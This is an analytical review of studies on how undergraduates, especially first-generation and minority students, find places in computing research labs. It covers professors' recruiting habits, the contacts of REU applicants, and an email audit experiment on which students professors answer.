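Some students who say they are unaware of opportunities have never thought of research as something an undergraduate could do, while others want to do it but don't know how to get a place, so they need different information. In the written comments that Boyd and Lazar collected, the most common obstacle was not knowing how to get involved. One physics major who wanted to do research wrote, "I haven't the faintest idea how to begin that process." A list of openings would help this student only if it also explained how to apply, and many labs have no application process.

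Knowing about research may also not be enough. Rodríguez Amaya, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Undergraduate research experiences*, surveyed 35 science and engineering students at a Hispanic-serving university in Texas. Latino and first-generation students knew more about research at the university than the researchers had expected, but had not taken part in it. This is weak evidence, because the survey was held at an open house for first- and second-year students, and the organisers had turned away applicants already involved in research. The awareness questions also covered professors' projects, publications and student conferences, but not whether any lab had room for an undergraduate.

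Baghban Karimi, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Science Research*, surveyed students and educators and examined practices at 40 institutions in several countries. Students' answers about their access to opportunities and how attainable research seemed differed significantly depending on their previous exposure to research. Exposure might make research seem more attainable, or students who already thought it attainable might have sought that exposure. The study also found that European institutions generally build more research into the curriculum, so students there can try it without first finding a lab that will take them.

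## How computing professors find undergraduates for their labs

Many labs have no set procedure for joining, so students who say they don't know how to get into research may not have missed anything. *It's usually not worth the effort unless you get really lucky* (Sharma, Nair and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed account from the professors' side. It is based on interviews with 12 professors who did computing-related research in several engineering departments at the University of California, Santa Cruz, a public research university with 18,000 undergraduates.

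Sharma and colleagues emailed over 100 engineering professors. They offered to run student reading groups on themes the professors proposed, and pointed out that the groups could bring undergraduates into the professors' labs. Seventeen professors filled in a survey, and 12 of them also gave a half-hour interview. The researchers acknowledge that the offer probably appealed most to professors who wanted more undergraduates or had trouble finding them. Most of the 12 already worked with one to five undergraduates each quarter. The other professors they emailed may include some with no interest in undergraduates and some whose labs were already full, but the two groups can't be distinguished from the study's data.

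Nine of the 12 professors belonged to the departments of computational media or computer science and engineering. The researchers don't report how many worked on machine learning, though one professor described a task in which preparing the training data was three quarters of the challenge. After seven interviews, the researchers settled on "misalignment" between professors and students as their main theme and asked the last five professors follow-up questions with it in mind, which could make the theme look more universal than it is. This is less of a problem for what the professors said about where they find students. Several findings each rest on one professor's remark, so the pseudonyms the researchers gave the professors help readers keep track of who said what.

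### PhD students, friends and classes

UC Santa Cruz had no central system for matching undergraduates with labs, so most of the professors relied on people they already knew. Ava's previous university had a single place for arranging undergraduate research, but at Santa Cruz Ava had to attract students and find money for them without help.

Aria left most undergraduate recruitment to PhD students. Lucas took on one undergraduate because a PhD student in the lab had been the undergraduate's teaching assistant. Such a referral rests partly on merit, since a teaching assistant has seen the student's work. But it helps only students whose teaching assistant happens to belong to a lab that is recruiting.

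Sam also asked graduate students to look for undergraduates, but without much success, because PhD students rarely mix with undergraduates. The best recruiters were master's students who had done their bachelor's degrees at the same university and still had undergraduate friends. An undergraduate has to know someone a year or two ahead who stayed for a master's to hear about a place this way. Students who transferred from another college, live at home or work in the evenings have probably had less chance to make such friends.

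Sharma and colleagues did not record the gender or race of the students whom each channel brought in, and nobody seems to have measured this for computing labs elsewhere. A rough calculation can still show which groups would lose out if people tend to refer others like themselves. Suppose PhD students fill all of a department's lab places, half with undergraduates from their own group and half with undergraduates chosen at random. The table applies this to the Computing Research Association's figures for computer science.

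| Group | Undergraduates | PhD students | Places filled by referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 24.4% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| Black, of US residents | 8.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Hispanic, of US residents | 15.7% | 6.2% | 11.0% |
| Nonresidents | 13.0% | 57.2% | 35.1% |

Women would lose no places overall, because they are as common among PhD students as among undergraduates. Black students would get about a quarter fewer places than their share of undergraduates would give them, Hispanic students about a third fewer, and international students far more. The one-half is invented, and the last row treats international students as a single group, although a PhD student from China may have no particular tie to an undergraduate from India. Still, the example suggests that referrals mainly hurt groups that make up a smaller share of a lab's current members than of the undergraduates.

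In *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), students complained that getting into AI research groups depended on insider connections, grades or luck. One added that the grades that counted were mostly first-year grades, which students can't improve later.

The professors' own classes were the other main channel at Santa Cruz. Jun recruited only from one course. Friends of students who had taken it sometimes wrote to Jun too, with little result. Aria taught no undergraduate class and so had no supply of undergraduates. Tessa had taught in a psychology department and had a lab full of psychology and cognitive-science students, but the lab needed people who could build robots. A student's chance of hearing about a lab can therefore depend on which professors teach which courses that year.

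Some labs were more open. According to Sharma and colleagues, one had a web page on getting involved, and another had advertised on an undergraduate research network. Oliver had taken in a few students who talked their way into lab meetings, and credited them with "extreme stubbornness". Oliver began mentoring them only once they had almost enough for a paper, so they must have done much of the work with little guidance.

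### Why professors prefer students they have taught

Manuel had more success with students who had done good work in a class than with those who came "out of the blue", of whom Manuel estimated that "zero percent" had worked out. In a class, a professor can see how a student works over several weeks. The student also learns what the professor is like and finds it easier to ask for help later.

The estimate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Manuel did not say how many such students had joined the lab. If there were five, and each had a 30% chance of succeeding, there would be about a one-in-six chance that all five would fail. Manuel may also have given strangers less time or tasks that were easier to abandon. The lab could not offer constant supervision, and a newcomer who doesn't know the professor might take longer to admit being stuck.

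A professor who stops taking students they don't already know cannot find out that some of them would have done well. Professors remember recruits who disappointed them, but a good student whose email went unanswered joins another lab or gives up on research without the professor knowing. The preference for known students could therefore last for years even if it were mistaken.

Large classes make it harder for professors to get to know their students. Oliver, a computing professor, used to know everyone in the class by the end of the course and was more likely to take students into the lab after getting to know them. The class now has more than 100 students, and Oliver doesn't know most of them. Oliver has also switched to standardised assignments from open-ended projects, which had given students a chance to stand out. The students a professor still gets to know in a class like this are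 presumably those who come to office hours, which takes confidence and free time.

### What professors look for

Many of the professors said they took undergraduates mainly for the students' benefit. Sam did not need them for the research and usually found them more of a distraction than a help, but thought the good ones needed more than classes to get into a strong graduate school. But how much time professors gave a student depended on whether the project was moving forward, so they looked for students who already had clear interests, useful skills and enough time.

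Tessa asks applicants which skill they want to build or what they want to learn, and doesn't invite those who answer "I'll do anything". Noah sees no point in taking someone whose interests lie outside the lab's work. But most undergraduates want a place partly to find out what interests them. Oliver thought hardly any of them know whether they want a PhD, and Sam said they don't know what the labs do.

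Students can learn to answer Tessa's question. *Ten simple rules for succeeding as an underrepresented STEM undergraduate* advises them to read professors' websites, ask current students what the professors are like to work for, and then send a polite email saying why they are interested and what they would like to do. Someone who has had this advice from a parent or a friend will sound focused, while an equally keen student who hasn't may think that offering to do anything shows enthusiasm, so the question partly tests whether applicants know what to say.

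Skills are easier for students without contacts to demonstrate. Ava looked for relevant courses, Noah checked whether applicants could handle the mathematics, and Isabella wanted students with more background because training takes so long. She had tried running what amounted to a summer school, with tutorials for newcomers twice a week, but it took too much time to continue. These requirements favour students who learned to program before college, because those students can meet the requirements in their first or second year. Others may need until their third, which leaves less time to produce a paper or earn a strong recommendation letter before PhD applications are due.

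The professors also wanted students who could work independently. Robert called this the hardest part of research and a skill students have to develop, but still wanted to see some sign of it beforehand. A course with weekly assignments gives students few chances to show it. Those who have built something of their own or worked in a lab before can show it much more easily.

Some professors set a small trial task before accepting a student. Sharma and colleagues describe tasks that a student could finish in a week or two and that wouldn't harm the project if left undone. Many applicants never came back. One professor, Tessa, reasoned that people without time for the task wouldn't have time for research either. Another, Keith, wanted to know whether applicants could manage even five hours a week.

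A trial is probably the best chance for a student whom nobody in the lab knows, because the student can show ability without a referral. Trials also favor applicants with free time, which is partly reasonable because research takes time. But a student with an evening job might fail a two-week trial during exams and still be able to do the research if it paid a wage. A flexible deadline would help if applicants knew about it. In a story that the researchers composed from the professors' remarks, the student learns from a friend that the deadline is "extremely lenient".

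A formal application process may still exclude students who can't afford unpaid work. In *From the Classroom to the Lab*, a psychology professor describes asking every applicant for a written application, a résumé and a transcript, then interviewing the most promising. New members usually volunteer before the lab offers them course credit, and the professor links this to the strong motivation of those in the lab. But students who can't afford to volunteer drop out at the same point as those who have lost interest, and the professor can't easily tell them apart.

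Professors have good reason to want students who will stay. Manuel described planning how to involve students in a project, only to have them disappear after months in the lab. Ecologists report in *Students as ecologists* that, in their experience, choosing self-motivated students who commit to a long project makes completion and publication more likely. At Santa Cruz, some students stay for only one quarter, about ten weeks, and many of them probably leave just as they start to save their mentor time.

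Vague criteria also leave room for bias. Lucas wanted some degree of interest and "a plausible story" that the student could handle the work, which two professors could easily judge differently. *Evidence-Based Strategies for Improving Diversity and Inclusion in Undergraduate Research Labs* cites an experiment in which professors rated male applicants for a lab manager's job as more competent than identical female ones, and as deserving more mentoring. The job was salaried, so the result may not apply exactly to undergraduates. The same article recommends clear, behaviour-based criteria and regular checks on whether a lab rates some types of student lower. A single lab takes too few students to distinguish a pattern from chance, so the criteria seem more useful there than the checks.

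### Whether mentoring time is the real limit

If labs are short of mentors, replacing informal recruitment with advertising might not create more places for undergraduates. Keith budgets 15 minutes of meeting time for an undergraduate, 30 for a master's student and an hour for a PhD student. Oliver described having a "fixed amount of time available to mentor", which a professor can spend on a few people or divide among more. If a lab has room for only four undergraduates, advertising the places could make access fairer, but each student who gained a place that way would displace another.

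Open recruitment also takes time. If 100 students apply and the professor spends 15 minutes on each, screening takes 25 hours, as much as Keith would need to meet ten undergraduates every week for a ten-week quarter. A referral from a PhD student takes a few minutes, so informal recruitment is attractive even to a professor who doesn't want to exclude anyone. The time required is also an argument for a shared application that staff or several labs screen together.

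Sharma and colleagues cite three surveys in which lack of time was the main barrier to supervising undergraduates. The surveys covered 71 professors at a state university in Georgia, 239 at three mainly undergraduate institutions and 106 in statistics. Professors who had not supervised an undergraduate in the past year were more likely to blame students' lack of preparation and motivation. They may have stopped because of bad experiences, or they may think poorly of undergraduates because they rarely work with them.

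Supervising an undergraduate probably takes more work outside the professor's fifteen-minute meetings than in them. Oliver always pairs undergraduates with graduate students. Keith, whose only graduate student did not get on well with undergraduates, avoided taking more of them. Noah would not assign a PhD student to an undergraduate who wasn't serious, because the lab was paying for the PhD student's time. In labs like these, the number of places depends on how many PhD students are willing and able to mentor. Lucas mentioned another demand, recommendation letters, which are all due in late December.

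The number of undergraduates a lab can take is not completely fixed either. Aria and Sam could not find enough undergraduates through their usual channels, so better advertising might have filled places in their labs without displacing anyone. Oliver, by contrast, was rebuilding a lab after leaving to work on a startup, and did not want undergraduates until it had enough people and projects to support them. A lab with several active students can take on a newcomer more easily than one with none, so capacity may grow in jumps.

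Labs can also have more undergraduates at a time by keeping each one longer. *Fundamental Discoveries in Enzymology through Undergraduate Research* describes how two chemistry professors, one of whom runs a computational lab, recruit three to four undergraduates a year. Most stay for at least a year and many for up to three, and the senior ones help train the newcomers. If a lab trains four newcomers a year, it has four undergraduates at a time when each stays one year and eight when each stays two. The four returning students need meetings but no basic training, and they can take over some of the mentoring from PhD students. If the lab has a fixed number of desks, however, longer stays leave fewer openings each year.

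Universities can change what professors gain from mentoring. In the Georgia survey, professors said that credit towards their teaching load, summer stipends and better-prepared students would do most to get them involved. West and Holles (2025), in *Undergraduate Research in Chemical Engineering*, found that few professors had undergraduate mentoring in their job description, although most said their dean supported it. Sharma and colleagues also cite a case study from Northern Arizona University, where the share of professors involved in undergraduate research rose from 60% to 94% after five changes aimed at the barriers there. This is only one case, but such a large rise suggests that time is not the only limit on professors' involvement, or that how they spend it can be changed.

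Time probably limits the number of undergraduates in labs that are already full, and recruitment limits it in labs that can't find suitable students. The interviews can't show how common each kind of lab is, and they probably over-represent labs looking for students. A department could find out by asking its professors whether, in the past year, they had turned away an undergraduate they wanted or left a place empty.

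### Whether AI has reduced the demand for assistants

Labs might also offer fewer places if AI can do the work they used to give beginners. Nobody seems to have measured this for undergraduates in computing labs. The nearest evidence is from economics, where authors often thank research assistants by name. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, examined 56,585 working papers from 24 series, mostly from universities, central banks and research networks. In the institutional series, the share of papers crediting any assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six.

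Fourie also compared papers by the same economist. Those that disclosed AI use credited 0.55 more named assistants than those that didn't. For comparison, papers without a disclosure credited an average of 0.83. One explanation is that each analysis takes less work with AI, so researchers attempt more of them. If AI halves the assistant hours an analysis takes, total hours rise only if the team runs more than twice as many analyses. The data don't show whether that happened, because acknowledgements list names, not hours. Another explanation may be that large projects are more likely to involve both AI and assistants.

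Other evidence gives some reason for concern. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that large firms narrowed their entry-level hiring after adopting an AI coding assistant, though labs take on juniors less for their output than firms do. In *Paper-Rich, Trainee-Poor*, Jamil (2026) argues that AI may let computing education professors publish as much with fewer students, but describes cuts in federal funding as the more immediate threat. If labs have fewer PhD students for either reason, they will also have fewer people to mentor undergraduates.

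*Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 457 software-engineering researchers in mid-2025 and found that they used AI mostly for writing and early planning, and less for collecting and analysing data, where a beginner would typically help. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and researchers' habits may have changed too recently for studies to show it. But Sam was already taking undergraduates whom the lab didn't need. For professors like Sam, AI would affect the number of places mainly by changing how much time it takes to mentor each student.

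## Whom applicants to summer research programmes already know

If professors find undergraduates through PhD students and their friends, a student's chances depend partly on whom the student already knows. The largest dataset on this comes from applications to the National Science Foundation's computing REU programmes between 2010 and 2021. Rorrer and colleagues analysed 16,733 applications from students who agreed to take part, counting each student once for every year they applied.

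Four of the application's 50 questions asked whether the applicant had an immediate family member, another family member, a non-faculty university contact or friends involved in research. The study calls the number of yes answers, from zero to four, research network capital. The score counts kinds of contact, so one friend in research counts as much as ten, and an aunt who researches biology counts as much as a PhD student in machine learning. It leaves out professors because the application had no question about them, although every applicant needed a letter from one.

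### Who has fewer contacts

Of the applicants, 22.2% had none of the four kinds of contact, 60.8% had one or two, and 5.4% had all four. The table gives the results by family background and race. Its averages are calculated from the study's percentages. The study groups Black, Latino and Indigenous applicants together, including multiracial applicants with any of those backgrounds.

| Applicants | No contact | Average number of kinds | Immediate family | Other family | Non-faculty university contact | Friends |
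|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22.2% | 1.4 | 15.6% | 15.7% | 42.6% | 69.5% |
| First-generation | 32.9% | 1.0 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 30.5% | 61.8% |
| Not first-generation | 19.9% | 1.5 | 18.5% | 18.1% | 45.2% | 71.2% |
| White | 21.1% | 1.5 | 17.1% | 17.2% | 43.2% | 70.2% |
| Asian, or Asian and White | 19.3% | 1.6 | 19.5% | 18.7% | 47.2% | 73.1% |
| Black, Latino and Indigenous | 26.0% | 1.3 | 10.0% | 11.0% | 38.4% | 66.1% |

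The gap between first-generation applicants and the rest is the largest, partly by definition, since parents who never went to college are rarely researchers. Without immediate family, the averages are 0.97 for first-generation applicants and 1.35 for the rest, so about two thirds of the gap remains. Friends and university contacts account for about 45% of the full gap, and a department can influence those by bringing undergraduates and PhD students together.

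According to the study's text, greater proportions of first-generation applicants and of Black, Latino and Indigenous applicants reported friends and university contacts, but its table shows lower proportions for both groups on both measures. The text also describes university contacts as these groups' main source of research network capital, but friends are far more common in the table.

The intended claim may have been that these applicants rely more on friends because they have fewer relatives in research. That would be true of first-generation applicants, for whom friends make up 62% of the kinds of contact reported, compared with 47% for other applicants. But the share of university contacts is about the same in both groups (31% and 30%). According to a note under the table, it includes only applicants with at least one contact. That can't be right, because those applicants would average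 1.8 kinds of contact each, and the percentages in the table add up to 140%, or 1.4 kinds each.

Men and women had almost the same number of contacts overall, but the gap between them varied by race. Among Black, Latino and Indigenous applicants, 29.2% of women and 24.6% of men had no contacts. Among White applicants, 18.9% of women and 22.0% of men had none. White women were also more likely than Black, Latino and Indigenous women to have friends in research (73.7% against 62.2%).

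### Who applied, and how that changed

Rorrer and colleagues tested for trends by comparing 2010 with 2021. The shares of first-generation applicants and of Black, Latino and Indigenous applicants fell significantly, and the share of women did not change significantly. These shares followed a different pattern in the years in between.

| Share of applicants | 2010 | 2013 | 2017 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
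| First-generation | 26.5% | 16.8% | 16.0% | 21.5% | 19.1% |
| Black, Latino and Indigenous | 34.2% | 30.3% | 28.4% | 32.7% | 25.9% |
| Women | 28.6% | 28.3% | 31.9% | 33.5% | 35.4% |
| Asian, or Asian and White | 8.1% | 13.7% | 22.5% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| White | 57.8% | 56.0% | 49.1% | 43.9% | 45.5% |

The first-generation share had already dropped to 12.9% by 2012 and then partly recovered. The study doesn't give the number of applicants each year, but its test results imply only about 160 in 2010. The 26.5% would then represent about 42 students and have a margin of error of seven percentage points. A few programmes with unusual applicants could have produced the whole decline.

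The decline for Black, Latino and Indigenous applicants depends on the 2021 figure. In 2020, their share was only 1.5 points below its 2010 level. The fall in 2021 could be the start of a trend or an effect of the pandemic, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which.

The small 2010 sample probably also explains why the rise in women's share was not significant. An average year had about 1,400 applicants. With samples of that size in 2013 and 2021, chance would almost never produce an increase from 28.3% to 35.4%.

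The rise in Asian applicants is too steady to be explained by an unusual first year. The study suggests that having more relatives in research was probably a main cause, but Asian applicants were only 2.4 percentage points more likely than White applicants to have an immediate family member in research, and the White share fell over the same period. Contacts could explain a rise only if they became more common among Asian students or more useful to them, and the study doesn't report contacts by year. Growth in the number of Asian students taking computing is a simpler explanation, though the study doesn't test it.

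These percentages don't show whether more or fewer students from a group applied. Computing enrolment in the survey the study cites tripled from 60,636 in 2011 to 182,810 in 2021, so a group could send many more applicants and still make up a smaller share of the total.

In 2021 women made up 35.4% of applicants but 22.3% of computing undergraduates. Black, Latino and Indigenous students made up 25.9% of applicants but about 18% of undergraduates. Rorrer and colleagues take these higher shares among applicants as a sign that REU programmes attract students from underrepresented groups.

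That is probably right for women, since the difference is so large. It is less certain for Black, Latino and Indigenous students, because the Taulbee enrolment figures leave out many historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges whose students can apply to an REU. Respondents to the Computing Research Association's 2023 survey of REU participants included students from tribal and two-year colleges.

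International students also complicate the comparison because, as Boyd and Lazar point out, many government-funded research places require US citizenship. International students make up about 13% of computing undergraduates. If the 18% is a share of all undergraduates, the share among domestic students is about 21%, and the gap shrinks from eight points to five.

First-generation students made up 19.1% of applicants in 2021, but the study has no figure for their share of computing students, so it is unclear whether 19.1% is low.

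### Whether contacts lead students to apply

The study's hypothesis was that students reach undergraduate research through an early interest in computing and strong research network capital. Its data can't test this because they cover only applicants. Of these, 69.5% had friends in research, but having such friends might be just as common among students who never apply. Even if each friend has only a one-in-five chance of being involved in research, a student with five friends has a 67% chance of knowing at least one who is.

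Among applicants, 32.9% of first-generation students and 19.9% of others knew nobody in research. This gap doesn't show whether contacts make students more likely to apply. If contacts made no difference to applying, the figures for all students would be the same. If knowing someone in research made a student twice as likely to apply, half of all first-generation students and a third of the others would have to know nobody to produce the same gap among applicants. The table gives the figures for several assumptions, supposing that a contact helps both groups equally.

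| Effect of a contact on the chance of applying | First-generation students with no contact | Other students with no contact | How much less often first-generation students would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| Doubles it | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| Triples it | 60% | 43% | 16% |
| Multiplies it by five | 71% | 55% | 22% |

The applicant data fit every row equally well. A survey asking the same four questions of computing undergraduates, whether or not they had applied, would show which row is closest to the truth. The last column suggests that a lack of contacts alone would not keep most first-generation students from applying, even if each contact helped a lot. The effect could be larger if having several contacts helps more than having one, since first-generation applicants rarely have more than two kinds of contact.

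The comparisons with enrolment suggest that contacts do not determine who applies. Women seem to apply more often than men, yet they have no more contacts. Black, Latino and Indigenous students have fewer contacts than White students and still appear to be overrepresented. Perhaps the programmes' recruiting makes up for missing contacts, or students who know nobody in a lab use the open application because they have no other way to join one. Students with good contacts may already have a place in a lab at their own university and not need a summer programme.

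Interest in research could also lead students to make contacts. Of the applicants who became interested in computing in elementary school, 47.0% had a university contact, compared with 36.8% of those whose interest began in college. A student who has been interested for ten years has had more time to meet people, and would probably be more likely to apply even without a contact.

Few applicants probably met all their contacts through earlier research. In the Computing Research Association's *Who has participated in an NSF CISE REU* (2023), a survey of about 600 participants from 2013 to 2021, 83% said the REU was their first formal research experience. The survey covered only students who got in, so the percentage may be different for applicants as a whole.

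The study also can't show whether contacts help applicants get chosen, because it has no data on selection. A friend who has done an REU can read a draft application or suggest which programmes to try. A professor who knows the people running a programme might help more, but the study didn't cover professors.

### Students who do research and students who don't

Boyd and Lazar's survey of science students does include people on both sides. The students also rated how much various people had helped or hindered them, on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral.

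| Influence | Students with research experience | Students without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 5.48 | 4.95 | 0.53 |
| Other mentors | 5.02 | 4.59 | 0.43 |
| Peers | 5.05 | 4.68 | 0.37 |
| Academic advisers | 5.06 | 4.74 | 0.32 |
| Family | 5.00 | 4.73 | 0.27 |

All five differences are statistically significant. The largest is for professors, the one group missing from the REU application, and the smallest is for family, where first-generation applicants were furthest behind. The university's office of undergraduate research made no significant difference (4.59 against 4.50). In written comments, 49 students described a professor as a help, and some said a professor had invited them to take part. Thirteen described professors as a bad influence on their research environment, or said friends had talked them out of taking part.

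These ratings measure influence, though, and students who knew nobody in research had none to rate. They could answer "not applicable", which removed them from the average. By the time of the survey, students who had done research had also worked with a professor, which would raise their rating of professors even if no professor had helped them get in. The survey also found that the share of first-generation students didn't differ significantly between those who had done research and those who hadn't, perhaps because many did their research in a course and didn't need a contact.

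Students with disabilities rated the people they knew as more helpful than the average student did. They made up 12.9% of students who had done research and 6.8% of those who hadn't. Among REU applicants, 48.3% of disabled students had a university contact, compared with 42.2% of others. Neither study shows why. Support services might introduce these students to more staff, or students who are comfortable disclosing a disability might also be more comfortable approaching people.

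*Access to undergraduate research experiences at a large research university* (2015) compared 46 physics students who had done research with 30 who hadn't. Those without experience tended to have heard about research from fewer sources and to be less familiar with the department's research groups. The sample is small, and the authors warn that students without research experience may have ignored a survey that didn't seem to apply to them. Students who join a lab also learn about other labs there, which may explain some of the difference in familiarity.

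In interviews for *Experiences shaping research career intention*, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous first-year medical students in the United States described classmates whose parents were doctors and who had known their mentors since before college. Interviewees without college-educated or employed parents said they had lacked the introductions that helped others find research mentors and authorships. One student had trouble asking for support because they did not know "what support might look like". Medicine is more of a family profession than computing, so contacts may matter less in a machine-learning lab.

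Contacts can also affect when a student starts research. *Familia, Redes, y Research* studied the social networks of 38 first-generation Latino science and engineering students at a Hispanic-serving research university, and found that students were applying to do research in their fourth year, too late to help with PhD applications due that autumn. The study's abstract mentions no comparison group, so students from other backgrounds at the same university may start just as late.

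*Unpaid work and access to science professions* reports how science graduates, rather than undergraduates, found their positions. Six months after finishing, 19.0% of those in paid or unpaid work had found their position through personal contacts such as family and friends. Unpaid workers were 9.3 percentage points more likely than paid workers to have used contacts, after adjusting for degree results and background. If the same is true of labs, students without contacts would be at the greatest disadvantage for unpaid places, which poorer students already find hardest to take. However, graduates from lower-status families were only one percentage point less likely than those from high-status families to have found their position through someone they knew.

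## An experiment with emails to 6,548 professors

A student who knows nobody in a lab usually has to email a professor they have never met. Some never do, and professors don't always reply to those who do. Guillory suggested that discomfort with approaching professors keeps some students out, but had no data on it, and there is still little evidence on which students hesitate. A large experiment from 2010 shows more clearly whom professors answer.

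### Why students hesitate to write

In *A Systematic Review of Barriers to Accessing Undergraduate Research for STEM Students*, Pierszalowski, Bouwma-Gearhart and Marlow (2021) set out to review what keeps students of colour in science and engineering from doing research. They screened 10,093 search results from 2000 to 2017 and found so little that they widened the review to all students and all subjects. Even then, they included only 18 articles.

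Two of the studies they describe deal with students' fear of approaching professors. In exit surveys at Northern Arizona University, psychology students said they had felt too intimidated to ask about research, or had asked too late. In interviews on five campuses, science students said they looked for signs that a professor was approachable before making contact outside class. The interviewees came from undergraduate research programmes, so they had already found places, and they were not talking specifically about asking for one.

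Some students don't write because they think they aren't good enough. In Boyd and Lazar's survey, about 15 of the 833 science students mentioned poor mental health or feeling like an impostor. A biochemistry major who eventually got into research had "often felt unqualified to get involved" and found professors' silence very discouraging. The true number is probably higher, because Boyd and Lazar didn't ask about this and students had to raise it themselves. *Exploring factors associated with research involvement of undergraduate students*, a survey of medical and health-science students at the University of Rwanda, reported it as a separate barrier, cited by 23.4% of respondents. Those students may have little in common with computing students in the United States.

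Such doubts seem most common at the start of a degree. Pierszalowski and colleagues cite a survey at four institutions in which first-year students were the most likely to say they weren't ready for research, although first- and second-years were more interested in it than older students.

Other students don't know the customs. *Navigating the Hidden Curriculum* (2026) uses the term "hidden curriculum" for a university's unwritten expectations, including how to start a conversation with a professor. *Ten simple rules for succeeding as an underrepresented STEM undergraduate* advises students to question a professor's current students, but even this assumes they know that strangers in a lab will answer. The article also suggests a paid job, such as a work-study position, as a way to start, but its examples of what to offer in the email include volunteering, which not everyone can afford.

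Bad experiences also put students off. A chemistry major who had not done research told Boyd and Lazar that the largest obstacle was "not liking how professors treat the undergrads researching with them". Pierszalowski and colleagues suggest that students of colour who face hostility or isolation in their subject may keep their distance from professors in general. They raise this as a question for future research and illustrate it with an invented student.

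None of these studies shows how many students give up before writing to a professor, or whether first-generation or Black students give up more often than others. A department could find out by asking students who wanted a place in a lab whether they had ever contacted a professor about one.

### Pathways and gateways

Milkman, Akinola and Chugh (2015), in *What Happens Before?*, studied what happens after a student emails a professor. They ran an audit study, in which researchers send identical requests under different names and compare the replies. Earlier audit studies had mostly looked at formal decisions, such as hiring. In one well-known study, employers called White applicants for interviews 50% more often than otherwise identical Black applicants.

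Milkman and colleagues call a formal decision with a deadline and a procedure, such as PhD admissions, a "gateway". A "pathway" is the informal process around it, including the advice, encouragement and research experience a student gets before applying. Universities can check their admissions decisions for bias, but they rarely know which emails their professors ignore.

A student whom professors ignore may decide not to apply for a PhD, or may apply with less advice, less of the research experience that committees want, and fewer contacts in the field. A study of admissions would miss these effects, because a committee could treat every applicant alike and still choose from a pool that professors' replies had already shaped.

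For undergraduates looking for a place in a lab, the pathway and the gateway are often the same. An REU has a form, a deadline and a selection process, but many labs have none of these. At those labs, the email is both the first contact and the application, so a student who gets no answer has no later stage at which to be judged more fairly.

### The emails

The researchers picked one professor at random from each of 6,300 PhD programmes at 259 universities in the United States. Including a small pilot, they emailed 6,548 professors once each in March or April 2010. Each email came from a fictional student who planned to apply for a PhD that autumn and asked for ten minutes to talk about the professor's work and about "any possible opportunities" to get involved in it. In half the emails the student asked to meet that day, and in the other half the following Monday.

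Only the day and the name varied. The researchers used 20 names, two for men and two for women in each of five groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Indian and Chinese. For example, the White men were named Brad Anderson and Steven Smith, and the Chinese women were named Mei Chen and Ling Wong. They had tested the names on 38 people with graduate degrees, who identified the intended race 97% of the time and the intended gender 98%.

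The professors didn't know they were in an experiment. Two university ethics boards waived the usual requirement for consent, because professors who knew would have behaved differently. The researchers promptly cancelled any meetings that professors offered and explained the study to them two weeks later.

The sample included extra professors from minority groups, each of whom got an email from a student of their own race, so the researchers could test whether a shared background helps. They weighted the reply rates to represent professors at these universities in general.

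### Who got a reply

Professors answered 67% of the emails, and 95% of the replies came within 48 hours. When the student wanted to meet the following week, 74% of White men got a reply, compared with 64% of everyone else. When the student wanted to meet the same day, the rates were 69% and 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. The table gives approximate rates for each group, calculated from rounded figures.

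| Sender | Reply rate, meeting next week | Reply rate, meeting the same day |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 74% | 69% |
| Hispanic women | 73% | 69% |
| White women | 71% | 70% |
| Black men | 68% | 66% |
| Black women | 66% | 72% |
| Hispanic men | 64% | 69% |
| Chinese men | 64% | 64% |
| Indian women | 63% | 67% |
| Indian men | 59% | 57% |
| Chinese women | 54% | 64% |

There were only about 300 to 400 emails of each kind per group, so the gap between any one group and White men has a margin of error of at least seven percentage points. The small shortfalls for White and Hispanic women could easily be due to chance, but those for Indian men and Chinese women in requests for the following week are too large to be. Indian men also did poorly with same-day requests, so the gap did not disappear for everyone.

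The researchers had predicted that timing would matter because someone who gets a request for today thinks mainly about whether it will fit into the day. With a week's notice, the same person can consider whether the meeting is worth having, and may fall back on stereotypes to decide. The wording of the replies gives this some support. Professors with a week's notice wrote slightly more about why to meet and less about how, and asked for the student's credentials more often.

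Another possible explanation is that professors have less choice about same-day requests, because those who are away can't meet anyone. But they can still write back, and the gap nearly vanished for replies to same-day requests as well as for meetings. With a week's notice, the reply rate was five percentage points higher for White men and three points lower for the other students than with same-day requests, so White men accounted for more of the change.

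The next-week emails are the better guide for a student who wants to join a lab, because the student is asking for the professor's time over the coming months.

The bias arose mainly in whether professors replied. When students asked to meet the following week, professors agreed to see 48% of White men and 38% of the others. Among students who got a reply, the rates were about 65% and 59%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across the whole experiment, Milkman and colleagues found no further bias in the decisions of professors who replied.

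### Engineering and computer science

The researchers sorted the professors into ten broad fields, one of which combined computer science with engineering and architecture. The table shows how much more often professors in each field answered White men than other students when the meeting was a week away. The gaps are adjusted for the professor's race, gender, rank and region. The salaries are field averages from a 2004 national survey and cover nine months of the year.

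| Field | Professors emailed | Average salary | Advantage of White men, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 265 | $63,651 | 25 |
| Education | 441 | $45,897 | 19 |
| Human services | 188 | $49,257 | 17 |
| Engineering and computer science | 1,125 | $71,107 | 11 |
| Health sciences | 343 | $69,222 | 11 |
| Life sciences | 1,051 | $70,123 | 11 |
| Natural sciences and mathematics | 850 | $60,245 | 8 |
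| Social sciences | 1,379 | $52,889 | 8 |
| Humanities | 668 | $46,375 | 8 |
| Fine arts | 209 | $38,023 | −7 |

The category that includes computing falls in the middle, with a gap of 11 points. The margin of error is about eight points either way, so the gap may be no different from the one in mathematics or in education. The category covers 14 narrower subjects, and the study gives no separate result for computer science or machine learning.

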